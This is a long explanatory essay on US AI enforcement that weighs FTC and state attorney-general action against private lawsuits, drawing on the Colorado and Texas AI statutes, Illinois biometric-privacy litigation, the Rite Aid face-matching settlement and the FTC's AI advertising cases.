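# The case for FTC and state attorney-general enforcement instead of private lawsuits over AI

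## Who can bring a case over AI harm in the United States

When an AI product deceives or injures someone in the United States, either a public agency or the person harmed can sue the company. The most important agencies are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business conduct across the country, and the offices of the state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. These agencies sue on the public's behalf, while the person harmed sues on her own. Older law allows both kinds of lawsuit, to different degrees, and state legislatures writing new rules for AI must decide each time whether to allow both again or leave enforcement to the agencies.

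The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face-matching software in hundreds of stores to spot suspected thieves. According to the complaint the FTC filed in 2023, employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them and called the police on them. CBS News reported that one of the people searched was an 11-year-old girl. The FTC took Rite Aid to court over this conduct, and the attorney general of the girl's state probably could too. Her family could also sue, but their legal grounds and the amount they could seek depend on where they live and which kind of claim their lawyer picks.

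### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's general power over consumer matters comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Section 5 is not specific to AI. In an overview of its authority, the FTC (2025) gives separate tests for deception and unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim, omission or act that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, which roughly means that it would affect the consumer's choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

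A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. Advertising a face-matching system as 99% accurate without ever having tested it is a deception problem. But if a store lets its staff search children based on untested matches, it has an unfairness problem, whatever it told its customers.

An FTC case usually starts with a nonpublic investigation. FTC staff send the company a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, testimony and written answers. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow the demand, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Once the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint and bring the case before the agency's own administrative judge, or go directly to a federal court for an injunction.

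A company can settle the administrative case by signing a consent order, a binding settlement in which it accepts duties without admitting liability and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC puts the agreement out for public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. If the company contests the case, it goes to trial before the administrative judge, and the decision can be appealed to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court.

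The FTC's power to obtain money is much weaker. It cannot obtain a civil penalty (money paid to the government as punishment) for most first violations of Section 5. It can seek one if a company breaks an order that already binds it, or knowingly breaks a rule in which the FTC has defined a particular practice as unlawful. It can also seek one if a company does what the FTC condemned in an earlier litigated case against someone else, and actually knew the practice was unlawful. Some narrower statutes carry their own penalties, but a new kind of AI harm will often fit none of these categories.

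Redress, meaning money returned to the people harmed, used to be easier for the FTC to get. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for years the FTC persuaded courts to order repayment in the same proceeding. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case in which a lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) is for stopping future conduct and does not authorise repayment for past conduct. Section 13(b) had been the FTC's primary means of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

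The remaining route to money, Section 19, is slower. The FTC must first win its administrative case and any appeals. It must then sue in district court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If a company breaches an FTC rule, however, it owes redress regardless of what it knew. The dishonesty standard fits a swindler in a typical lending case better than a retailer that failed to test its software. Unless a careless company agrees to pay in a settlement, a Section 5 case against it may well end in orders without any payment.

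Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. Only the FTC can enforce it, and federal courts have refused since the 1970s to infer a private claim. The family of the girl in the store can send the agency a complaint and, like any other member of the public, comment on a proposed settlement, but they cannot make the FTC take the case.

### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection act, usually modelled in part on Section 5 and enforced by the attorney general. An attorney general can generally demand documents, sue for an injunction, seek redress and ask for civil penalties. These penalties are typically available for a first violation, so an attorney general is better placed than the FTC to obtain money. In Colorado, penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

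These acts cover AI without amendment. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm that tracks the attorneys general, found them applying consumer protection and licensing law to AI "without waiting for AI-specific legislation". Connecticut's attorney general, for example, issued a memorandum confirming that his office will use existing consumer law against companies whose misuse of algorithms leads to discrimination. Attorneys general also form coalitions across state and party lines, so a company can face several of them at once.

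### Three kinds of private suit

"Private lawsuits over AI" covers three rather different things, and the dispute over enforcement does not bear on them equally.

Injury claims rest on tort law, which judges have mostly made case by case, and don't require an AI statute. A plaintiff can allege negligence or use product liability law, under which the maker of a defective product may owe damages even if it was careful. Either way, she has to prove that she suffered harm and that the defendant caused it. Whether software counts as a "product" has been in real doubt, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a 2025 decision in which a New York trial court let strict liability and negligence claims go ahead against social media companies over the design of their algorithms. The wrongly searched shopper would probably start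 with tort as well, claiming negligence or unlawful detention.

Most of the state acts that attorneys general enforce also let consumers sue. Consumers typically claim that a company misled them and they lost money. Each person's loss is often small, so lawyers tend to bring these cases as class actions.

New York recently expanded its general consumer protection law, but only the attorney general can enforce the new provisions. The law had covered only deceptive practices, and private suits must still allege deception. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that the FAIR Business Practices Act adds unfair practices, defined much as the FTC defines them, and abusive ones. Abuse includes materially interfering with a person's ability to understand a product's terms. It also includes taking unreasonable advantage of a person's ignorance of the risks, inability to protect their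 own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interest. The reliance provision could apply to a chatbot that users treat as a confidant.

The shopper's main complaint, a search based on a bad match, is about unfairness. In New York, the attorney general could sue over it under this statute, but the shopper could do so only if her lawyer recast the store's silence about its cameras as deception.

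The third kind of suit depends on a private right of action, a clause in a statute that lets private persons sue over a violation of it. Legislators fight mainly over this kind of suit, because it does not exist until they create it. Under such a clause in an AI law, the plaintiff can sue for breach of the new duty itself, and sometimes she can collect statutory damages, a fixed sum owed without proof of the amount she lost. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, lets people sue over tools whose primary purpose is to copy their face or voice without permission. They can seek an injunction, destruction of the offending material and actual damages, but not statutory damages. Stortz, Callen and Love, in *Litigation Minute*, described private rights of action as the exception among early state laws on generative AI, most of which left enforcement to an agency.

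### What recent AI laws provide

Colorado has twice chosen agency enforcement over private lawsuits. Its 2024 AI act gave individuals no right to sue, and its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives them none either. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, schooling, health care and essential public services. Companies must tell people that they use such a system and explain its role after an adverse decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

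A breach of these duties counts as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer act. Ordinarily that would let consumers sue, so the legislature added that only the attorney general may enforce the duties and that any conflicting part of the consumer act does not apply. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company a sixty-day cure period to fix it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

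Individual Coloradans cannot sue to enforce the rights created by the state's amended AI law, a restriction the privacy group EPIC objects to in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. They can still sue under other laws, because the AI law preserves existing remedies, including those under product liability and anti-discrimination law. It also sets out how to divide fault in discrimination suits between the developer that built a system and the deployer that used it. The notices it requires might help these plaintiffs, who often don't know that software played a part in rejecting them.

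The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, gives the state attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it, although licensing agencies can impose some follow-up sanctions. The act provides no basis for a private suit over a violation "of this chapter or any other law". A consumer's formal role is to file a complaint on the attorney general's website, which can prompt an investigation. Before suing, the attorney general must always give the company sixty days' written notice. If the company fixes the problem in that time, documents how, and changes its policies where necessary, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, the company faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

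Neither law would do much for the shopper. Colorado's list of covered decisions does not mention access to stores. The Texas act bars only government bodies from certain uses of biometric identification. It also adds an exemption to the state's separate biometric privacy law for AI systems that detect or prevent illegal activity, which would seem to include shoplifting.

California and New York have also left enforcement of their laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, to public officials. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, these penalties can reach $1 million, and only whistleblowers have a private right of action. New York's RAISE Act imposes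 similar duties from January 2027, though accounts differ on which public body enforces it. Orrick says the attorney general can sue for $1 million over a first violation and up to $3 million over later ones, while Troutman Pepper Locke says enforcement falls to the state's Department of Financial Services. This is probably the least controversial use of agency enforcement, because a missing safety report injures nobody in particular and so leaves no obvious plaintiff.

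California does let people sue over companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" (a real and concrete harm) from a violation seek an injunction, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company that broke one duty to 50,000 users, each of whom could show some injury, would owe at least $50 million. These remedies are in addition to any others the user has.

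In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom added to the 2025 clause by signing another statute, Adam's Law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the statute as a substantial expansion of the state's chatbot rules. New York's law on AI companions, by contrast, does not expressly let users sue, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### Enforcing a new law through an old one

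Even when a law includes no private right of action, people may still be able to sue over violations of it by using other laws. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the usual approach, using New York's AI companion and algorithmic-pricing laws as examples. A plaintiff can sue under the state's general ban on deceptive practices, which allows private suits, and argue that the company deceived her by violating the new law. Or she can bring a product liability claim and use the duties in the new law to support an argument that the chatbot was defective. New York courts have accepted the deception argument in some cases and rejected it in others.

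How well this works depends heavily on how the law is drafted. The Texas and Colorado clauses look designed to prevent it, with some reason. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that many people feared lawyers would exploit ambiguities in Colorado's earlier act, even though that act also gave individuals no right to sue. Maine's chatbot law, by contrast, does not say who may sue and classes a violation as an unfair trade practice, which Frankfurt Kurnit regards as "practically inviting private enforcement". A Minnesota pricing bill names only the attorney general as enforcer, but Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026) note in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* that a separate law, the state's Private Attorney General Act, would in effect let individuals enforce it anyway.

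A plaintiff who gets past the threshold may still recover nothing. She cannot claim the civil penalties reserved to the attorney general, so she has to show a loss that the older statute recognises. Frankfurt Kurnit gives the cautionary example of *Chowning v. Kohl's*, a California case about misleading discounts at the retailer. Every proposed measure of shoppers' losses was either legally unavailable or came to zero, and the court dismissed the claims. Kohl's still had to litigate to that point, and Frankfurt Kurnit warns that plaintiffs with weak remedies can use the cost of a class action or mass arbitration to extract a large settlement.

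## The arguments for agency enforcement and the replies to them

People who want agencies to enforce AI law can mean two different things. The narrow thesis is that new AI statutes should not create a private right of action, but people injured by AI systems should remain free to sue under older law. The broad thesis is that agency enforcement should replace private suits generally, including those people can already bring.

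*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025) is the fullest statement of the narrow thesis. Goldberg and Hansen would keep private litigation for people with actual injuries. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank close to the Democratic Party. Both are lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies against this kind of suit, which is a reason to check their numbers, though not to dismiss their arguments.

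Business groups also hold the narrow thesis, and sometimes go beyond it. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *A Bad Match* (2021) argues against the private right of action in one Illinois statute. In another paper for the institute, Mark Brennan of the law firm Hogan Lovells also complains of a "flood" of privacy tort suits, which is closer to the broad thesis.

A group of law professors made the broad argument more openly in a brief in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, the 2011 Supreme Court case on arbitration clauses that bar class actions. They argued that even if consumers could no longer pursue small claims, companies would still be held accountable because attorneys general and federal agencies oversee them. Fitzpatrick (2020), a Vanderbilt law professor who considers himself a conservative, found this argument "very curious" coming from his own side.

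### Investigating before suing

Goldberg and Hansen's first argument applies particularly well to AI. If an insurer's software offers worse contracts to one ethnic group, the fault may lie with the developer that trained the model, the deployer that adapted it, or an employee who misused it. An attorney general can demand documents from all of them before accusing anyone, whereas private lawyers, according to Goldberg and Hansen, "sue first and ask questions later".

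Private lawyers cannot issue a civil investigative demand, so they usually have to file a suit to see a company's internal records. In *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law*, Scholz (2022) counts this forced disclosure among the main benefits of private suits, along with the knowledge that private people bring. A rejected job applicant, for example, knows about the rejection long before any attorney general does.

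*Litigation and Reform* (Farhang, 2011) reports that private parties litigated about 97% of the more than 1.6 million suits filed to enforce federal laws over the preceding decade. The figure covers everything from antitrust to labour law, and it doesn't show how many of the suits deserved to win. Still, a legislature that bars private suits should expect most of those cases to disappear, since agencies would need to grow enormously to absorb them. The investigation argument is a better reason to let an agency go first than to bar private suits altogether.

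### Fitting the response to the fault

An attorney general who finds a violation can take no action, order a correction or seek a penalty. Goldberg and Hansen think this choice requires "prosecutorial judgment, not a for-profit motive", especially where a developer could not have foreseen what a user would do with its model. A lawyer paid a share of the proceeds has little reason to accept a correction and an apology instead of money.

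Their main evidence comes from California's consumer privacy law. In July 2021 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that 75% of the companies his office had sent cure notices to had come into compliance. He also found that the notices helped his office distinguish companies acting in good faith from those that needed punishing.

The figure is encouraging, but it is limited evidence. It is the office's own account of roughly its first year of enforcing the law, most of it under Bonta's predecessor, and Goldberg and Hansen cite it as advocates. It covers only companies that received a notice, so it cannot show how many others broke the law unnoticed, or whether the companies that fixed their violations kept complying. Many privacy violations are also easier to repair than hiring discrimination. A company can add a missing link to its website, but if it fixes its hiring software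 within sixty days, the people it wrongly rejected will still have lost the job.

Opponents also worry that if the first violation carries no penalty, a company can wait to comply until the attorney general finds the violation and sends a notice. The Illinois Supreme Court made this point about the state's biometric law, reasoning that substantial liability gives companies "the strongest possible incentive" to prevent problems in advance. Officials who have discretion to forgive violations can also choose not to enforce the law at all. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* warns that presidential administrations increasingly use their control of enforcement to roll back laws that they cannot repeal.

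Goldberg and Hansen would restrict the agencies too. They oppose financial penalties unless someone used the AI maliciously and caused specific, identifiable harm, and they want compliance with the statute to be a complete defence. Under the first rule, a shop that carelessly had its guards search children because of faulty face matches would pay no penalty to anyone. A reader can accept all their arguments about prosecutorial judgment and still reject these limits, because the limits concern how much enforcement there should be, regardless of who does it.

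### Lawyers who live on fees

Legislators give the most weight to the complaint about money. When a statute sets a fixed amount of damages for each violation, a lawyer can look for a small error that a company repeated thousands of times, recruit a client or two, and file a class action that the company would rather settle than fight. Goldberg and Hansen point to the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 for each one. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before.

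They also recall California before 2004, when lawyers could sue over misleading conduct without a client who had lost anything. Car dealers faced suits for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate", and nail salons for using one bottle of polish on several customers. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property. (Goldberg and Hansen include a suit over Subway's slightly short "foot-long" sandwiches among those that provoked the vote, but the article they cite for it dates from 2013.)

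Supporters of private lawsuits reply that contingency fees make small claims possible, since it makes no sense to pay a lawyer by the hour to recover $500. If a company takes $500 from each of 100,000 people, it keeps the $50 million unless an agency sues or a lawyer brings the case for a share of the total.

The meaning of "technical" is also disputed. Many AI statutes consist largely of disclosure duties, such as telling people that software will help decide on their loan or that they are talking to a machine. People rarely lose money because a notice is missing, so a rule barring private suits over technical violations would leave enforcement of those duties entirely to the attorney general. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one values the notice itself. Public lawyers can also be tempted by headlines and re-election, and Goldberg and Hansen concede that there have been "questionable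 state attorney general actions".

### One enforcer, clearer rules

A single public enforcer can pick its cases to develop the law in a sensible order and use each consent order to show the industry what it expects. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* credits public enforcement with greater political accountability and more coherent policy. Under private enforcement, legal questions reach the courts in whatever order plaintiffs file suits. Illinois companies waited eleven years to learn whether a plaintiff under the biometric law had to show harm, and fifteen to learn how to count violations.

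But a consent order binds only the company that signs it, and because the parties settle, no court decides what the statute means. The Illinois rulings came late, but they bound everyone in the state. There is also a single enforcer only within a state, and a company that operates nationally faces the FTC and dozens of attorneys general, who may disagree. The argument better supports letting an agency write rules than letting only the agency sue.

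### The remedies people already have

The narrow thesis depends on its last argument, that injured people can already sue. Goldberg and Hansen cite 2024 guidance from the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon that existing law on deception and discrimination applies to AI, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over AI-assisted decisions. They also warn, in a point that deserves more attention, that a class action for people without injuries may end in a settlement that pays everyone a little and extinguishes the claim of the one member who was badly hurt.

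These remedies may be worth little in practice. *Privacy Qui Tam* argues that Supreme Court decisions on arbitration, class actions and standing (the requirement of a concrete injury) have made private enforcement "increasingly infeasible". A consumer who clicked "I agree" may have given up her right to join a class action. Older laws are also limited to the categories they were written for. In New York, for instance, the wrongly searched shopper cannot sue for unfairness under the general consumer statute, and the privacy group EPIC has a similar complaint about Colorado's AI law.

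Goldberg and Hansen rely on state consumer protection acts as the fallback for injured people, but a few pages later they describe a history of abusive private suits under the same acts. The two views are compatible only if courts require real harm, which is why much of the dispute concerns one state whose courts did not require it.

### What happened in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids companies from collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data without written notice and written consent. "Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue for actual damages or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. The fixed sum is $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

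For years almost nobody used it. Then in January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case about an amusement park that had taken a boy's fingerprint for his season pass. The court held that he was "aggrieved" because the park had violated his statutory rights, and that he did not need to show any further harm.

Filings rose sharply, although counts differ. The defence lawyers Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik (2019) found 15 class actions from 2008 through 2016 and 151 in the 148 days after *Rosenbach*. Goldberg and Hansen give 9 cases in the year before the ruling and 134 in the year after, using numbers from Harger's *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (2023), a study for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. Those numbers are almost certainly too low, since Maatman and colleagues had already counted 151 cases by June 2019. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal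 Reform reports nearly 300 suits in 2019, about four times the 2018 number.

A fourfold increase in a year is still large, but far smaller than the fifteenfold increase in Harger's count. The *Rosenbach* ruling clearly mattered, although growth had begun before it, in about 2017.

Goldberg and Hansen write that plaintiffs received an average of "merely $506, compared to $11.5 million for the lawyers". In Harger's study, $506 is the average payment to one claimant, and $11.5 million is the average revenue of one law firm from one case. This compares one person's payment with the revenue of a firm that represented a whole class. In a hypothetical $50 million settlement, lawyers who took 30%, the average cap on fees in Harger's sample, would receive $15 million. If 65,000 people shared the rest, each would get about $540, even though the claimants together would receive 70% of the money (a little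 less after administrative costs).

The sample is also small. Harger's averages come from eight settlements of consumer cases, while 88% of the suits she found were disputes between workers and employers over fingerprint time clocks. The individual payments she reports ranged from $106 to $2,281. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker* lists examples of about $163 to $570 per class member, including some from employment cases. For someone who lost no money, $500 is not obviously a bad result. If 30% is too much for the lawyers, a legislature or a judge can cap fees without abolishing the suits.

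### Seventeen billion dollars for fingerprints

The best evidence against the Illinois law is the White Castle case. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her fingerprint to use the computer and see her pay stubs. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that a company collecting fingerprints without consent breaks the law with every scan, not just once per worker.

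White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers. At $1,000 per violation, that means 17 million violations, or roughly 1,790 per worker. A worker who scanned once each working day could reach that number in under four years, because sending the scan to the outside firm that checked it was a separate violation. At $1,000 per person, the total for the same conduct would be $9.5 million.

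The $17 billion figure was White Castle's own warning, and no court ordered it to pay that amount. The court was deciding when claims arise. The American Association for Justice (2022), which represents trial lawyers, argued in a brief supporting Cothron that the amount of damages was not before the court. The majority said that damages under the act are discretionary and that nothing in it suggests an intent to destroy a business. It also asked the legislature to make its intent clear. But the possibility that a judge will limit damages later is little reassurance to a company deciding whether to settle.

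The Illinois legislature responded in August 2024 by amending BIPA so that repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation with one recovery. Several trial courts refused to apply the amendment to pending cases, but the Seventh Circuit reversed them on April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the amendment changed the remedy but not the prohibited conduct, and that under Illinois law such changes apply to pending cases. Goldberg and Hansen's firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, welcomed the decision as "a positive development" for defendants in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The decision is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would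 hold, so the state court could still disagree.

New class actions fell by about 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to counts by the law firm Duane Morris reported in Legal Newsline (2026). The firm largely credits the amendment. John Ochoa, another defence lawyer, told Legal Newsline that plaintiffs' lawyers "are running out of people to sue". Both explanations could be right. Maatman told the same outlet that lawyers now prefer classes of more than 1,000 people, which spares the small employers that business groups had worried about most.

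Private lawsuits can also expose large companies to heavy liability. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) describes a class action over the feature that groups faces in Apple's Photos app. This summer the appeals court declined to hear Apple's challenge to the class, which may include 6.5 million people. If each member recovered once, Apple could owe between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion. Apple says it cannot access the face data and does not know who appears in anyone's albums.

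Most of the largest damages totals under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) result from how the law was drafted rather than from private enforcement. It sets a fixed sum per violation, requires no proof of harm and, until 2024, counted every scan as a separate violation. Public enforcement can produce similarly large totals. Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023) describes *Texas v. American Blastfax*, a suit brought by the State of Texas, in which the court cut damages from $500 per violation to seven cents because the total would have exceeded $2.34 billion. Under Colorado's consumer protection act, which allows up to $20,000 per violation, one violation for each of White Castle's 9,500 workers could bring a penalty of $190 million.

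An attorney general would be very unlikely to demand that much from a hamburger chain over pay stubs. The critics have a point here, and better drafting does not fully address it. A private lawyer with a valid claim for 6.5 million people has every reason to bring it, whether or not it serves the public. But a legislature can reduce what that lawyer stands to gain, as Illinois did.

### Designs in between

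The simplest compromise is to require proof of injury. Goldberg and Hansen report that a similar requirement, which Congress added to federal securities law in 1995, "largely worked": plaintiffs had to identify the false statement and show an actual loss. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that a private right of action in an AI bill should be a "non-starter", because it suggests that a legislature can fix the problems with such a right. Deciding what counts as harm is difficult, though. A child who was searched clearly qualifies, but the answer is less clear for someone whose face a shop scanned without keeping the image. American Action Forum's *A Primer on Data Privacy Enforcement Options* warns that too broad a definition could deter innovation by creating uncertainty and fear of aggressive enforcement. But if the definition is too narrow, individuals will again be unable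 to enforce the notice duties.

A legislature can also allow only actual damages, as Tennessee did in its law against copying people's voices and faces. This removes the multiplication, but also most of the reason to sue when losses are small or hard to measure, unless the statute makes the losing company pay the plaintiff's lawyer.

A third possibility is to make the plaintiff notify the attorney general before suing. The attorney general would then have, say, sixty days to take over the case, get the defendant to fix the violation or step aside. This keeps much of the appeal of agency enforcement, including the investigation and the chance to forgive an honest mistake. The requirement only screens private suits if they can go ahead when the attorney general does nothing; otherwise, the state in effect has exclusive enforcement.

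Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, argued for giving administrative agencies a larger role in controlling private suits. *Privacy Qui Tam* proposes letting a private person sue over an injury to society and keep part of the recovery, which would avoid some of the obstacles that now block ordinary privacy suits. This proposal would not satisfy people who object to lawyers enforcing the law for profit.

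Vermont came close to testing a limited private right of action in 2024. According to Goldberg and Hansen, the legislature passed a data privacy bill that let people sue only data brokers and companies handling the data of at least 100,000 residents, in a state of about 650,000. The right would have begun in 2027 and expired in 2029. In April 2024, an insurance trade group gave legislators the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's briefing on the Illinois experience.

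Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill in June. He objected that letting people sue would make Vermont "more hostile than any other state" to many companies, and that the prospect was already frightening small ones. But the bill would have let people sue only businesses that traded in data or held data on more than one in seven Vermonters, and few small businesses hold that much.

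## What agency cases over AI have achieved, compared with private suits

The argument for agency enforcement rests partly on a prediction that the FTC and the state attorneys general will find serious violations, stop them and get money back for victims where they can. They have now settled enough cases over AI to test that prediction. In a few of these cases, private plaintiffs had already sued the same company over similar conduct.

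### Rite Aid

Rite Aid used face matching from 2012 to 2020. Employees uploaded pictures of people the company suspected of crimes, often blurry stills from security cameras or phones. When the software matched a customer to one of the pictures, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC, one picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another picture, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, led to more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area.

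The FTC's main claim against Rite Aid was unfairness. It alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software, even though the vendor expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy. Rite Aid knew about the false matches before it hired a second vendor, and again did not ask for test results.

A customer would have struggled to bring the Rite Aid case. The company told employees not to reveal its facial recognition system, so a person thrown out of a store had no obvious way to learn that a face match was the reason, let alone that the same picture was setting off alerts across the country. The case is the strongest support for the argument that agencies have an advantage because they can investigate before suing.

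The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company must delete the images it collected and any algorithms built from them. Before it uses another biometric security system, it must have proof that the system is accurate. It must then keep testing the system and shut it down if errors put customers at risk. It must also notify people in writing when it adds them to the database or acts against them.

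These duties came more than eleven years after the face matching began. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the agency filed its complaint on December 19, 2023, and a federal judge entered the order the following February. Rite Aid disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, it said it had used the technology in a pilot at a limited number of stores and ended the pilot before the FTC started investigating. If so, the order prevented a repeat and warned other retailers, but it did not stop any ongoing use.

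Rite Aid's customers received no money from the settlement. Retail Dive reported that it included no financial penalties, and an FTC spokesperson pointed to the 2021 Supreme Court ruling that took away the agency's usual way of getting money back for consumers. The ruling explains the lack of repayment better than the lack of a penalty, because the FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order, which could have led to a civil penalty. But Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement, and a penalty would have gone to the government. To seek compensation, the family of the 11-year-old girl whom employees searched would have to sue.

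### Operation AI Comply and later advertising cases

The FTC's other AI cases look quite different. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases (FTC, 2024). Four concerned exaggerated claims about AI products. The fifth was against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and the FTC later withdrew its order in that case. The agency has since brought more advertising cases, including those against Workado and Cox Media Group.

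| Company | What it told customers | FTC complaint | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | AI-powered online shops would bring a guaranteed income | June 2024 | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ascend Ecom | AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month | September 2024 | $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | An "AI-powered" shop could earn $10,000 a month | September 2024 | $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended |
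| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | September 2024 | $193,000 |
| Workado | Its detector classified text as human or AI-written with 98% accuracy | April 2025 | None |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | AI found buyers by listening through smart devices | May 2026 | $930,000 |

The FTC was most effective against the three online-shop schemes. Customers paid tens of thousands of dollars for shops that, according to the FTC, rarely earned what the sellers promised. In each case, the FTC persuaded a federal court to halt the business temporarily and put it under a receiver, a person who takes control of a company's assets. The defendants in all three cases then agreed to permanent bans on selling business opportunities.

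The judgments total about $50 million, but the victims will get less. The orders suspend part of each judgment because the defendants could not pay, and customers' recovery depends on how much the FTC can collect from the remaining assets. At Ecommerce Empire Builders, these include rental properties and luxury watches, according to the FTC. The FTC will also use Ascend's bank accounts and the proceeds of its property sales to compensate customers. In both cases, the full judgment becomes due if the defendants lied about their finances.

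The FTC could seek money in the Ascend case because it had more than Section 5 to rely on. Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025) lists the Business Opportunity Rule among the grounds for the suit, and the FTC can get redress more easily when a company has broken a rule. If a similar rule had required shops to test face-matching software, Rite Aid's customers might have had a better chance of compensation.

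The court entered the order against Ecommerce Empire Builders in May 2025, about eight months after the FTC sued, and the order against Ascend followed in August. Both came quickly for litigation, but Ascend had been operating since 2021, so its earliest customers waited about four years.

The FBA Machine case is a particularly good argument for public enforcement. The business was originally called Passive Scaling, and its customers sued when the promised income failed to appear. Its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, responded by changing the name in 2023 and kept operating until the FTC's case put him out of business. The FTC will use the contents of several financial accounts and the proceeds of property sales for redress.

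### The robot lawyer

Private plaintiffs also sued DoNotPay before the FTC acted against it, with mixed results. The company sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, it had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and it employed no lawyers.

LawNext's *In Case of 'Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer'* (2023) describes three private suits against DoNotPay. An Illinois law firm brought one on behalf of every law firm in the country, but a judge dismissed it because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it. A plaintiff named Lee dropped the second after the judge sent it to arbitration. The third plaintiff, Jonathan Faridian, was a customer who said that some of his legal documents were too badly drafted to use. DoNotPay agreed to settle with him in June 2024, three months before the FTC announced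 its case. The terms are confidential, according to JDJournal's *Robot Lawyer DoNotPay Settles Lawsuit Over Unauthorized Practice* (2024).

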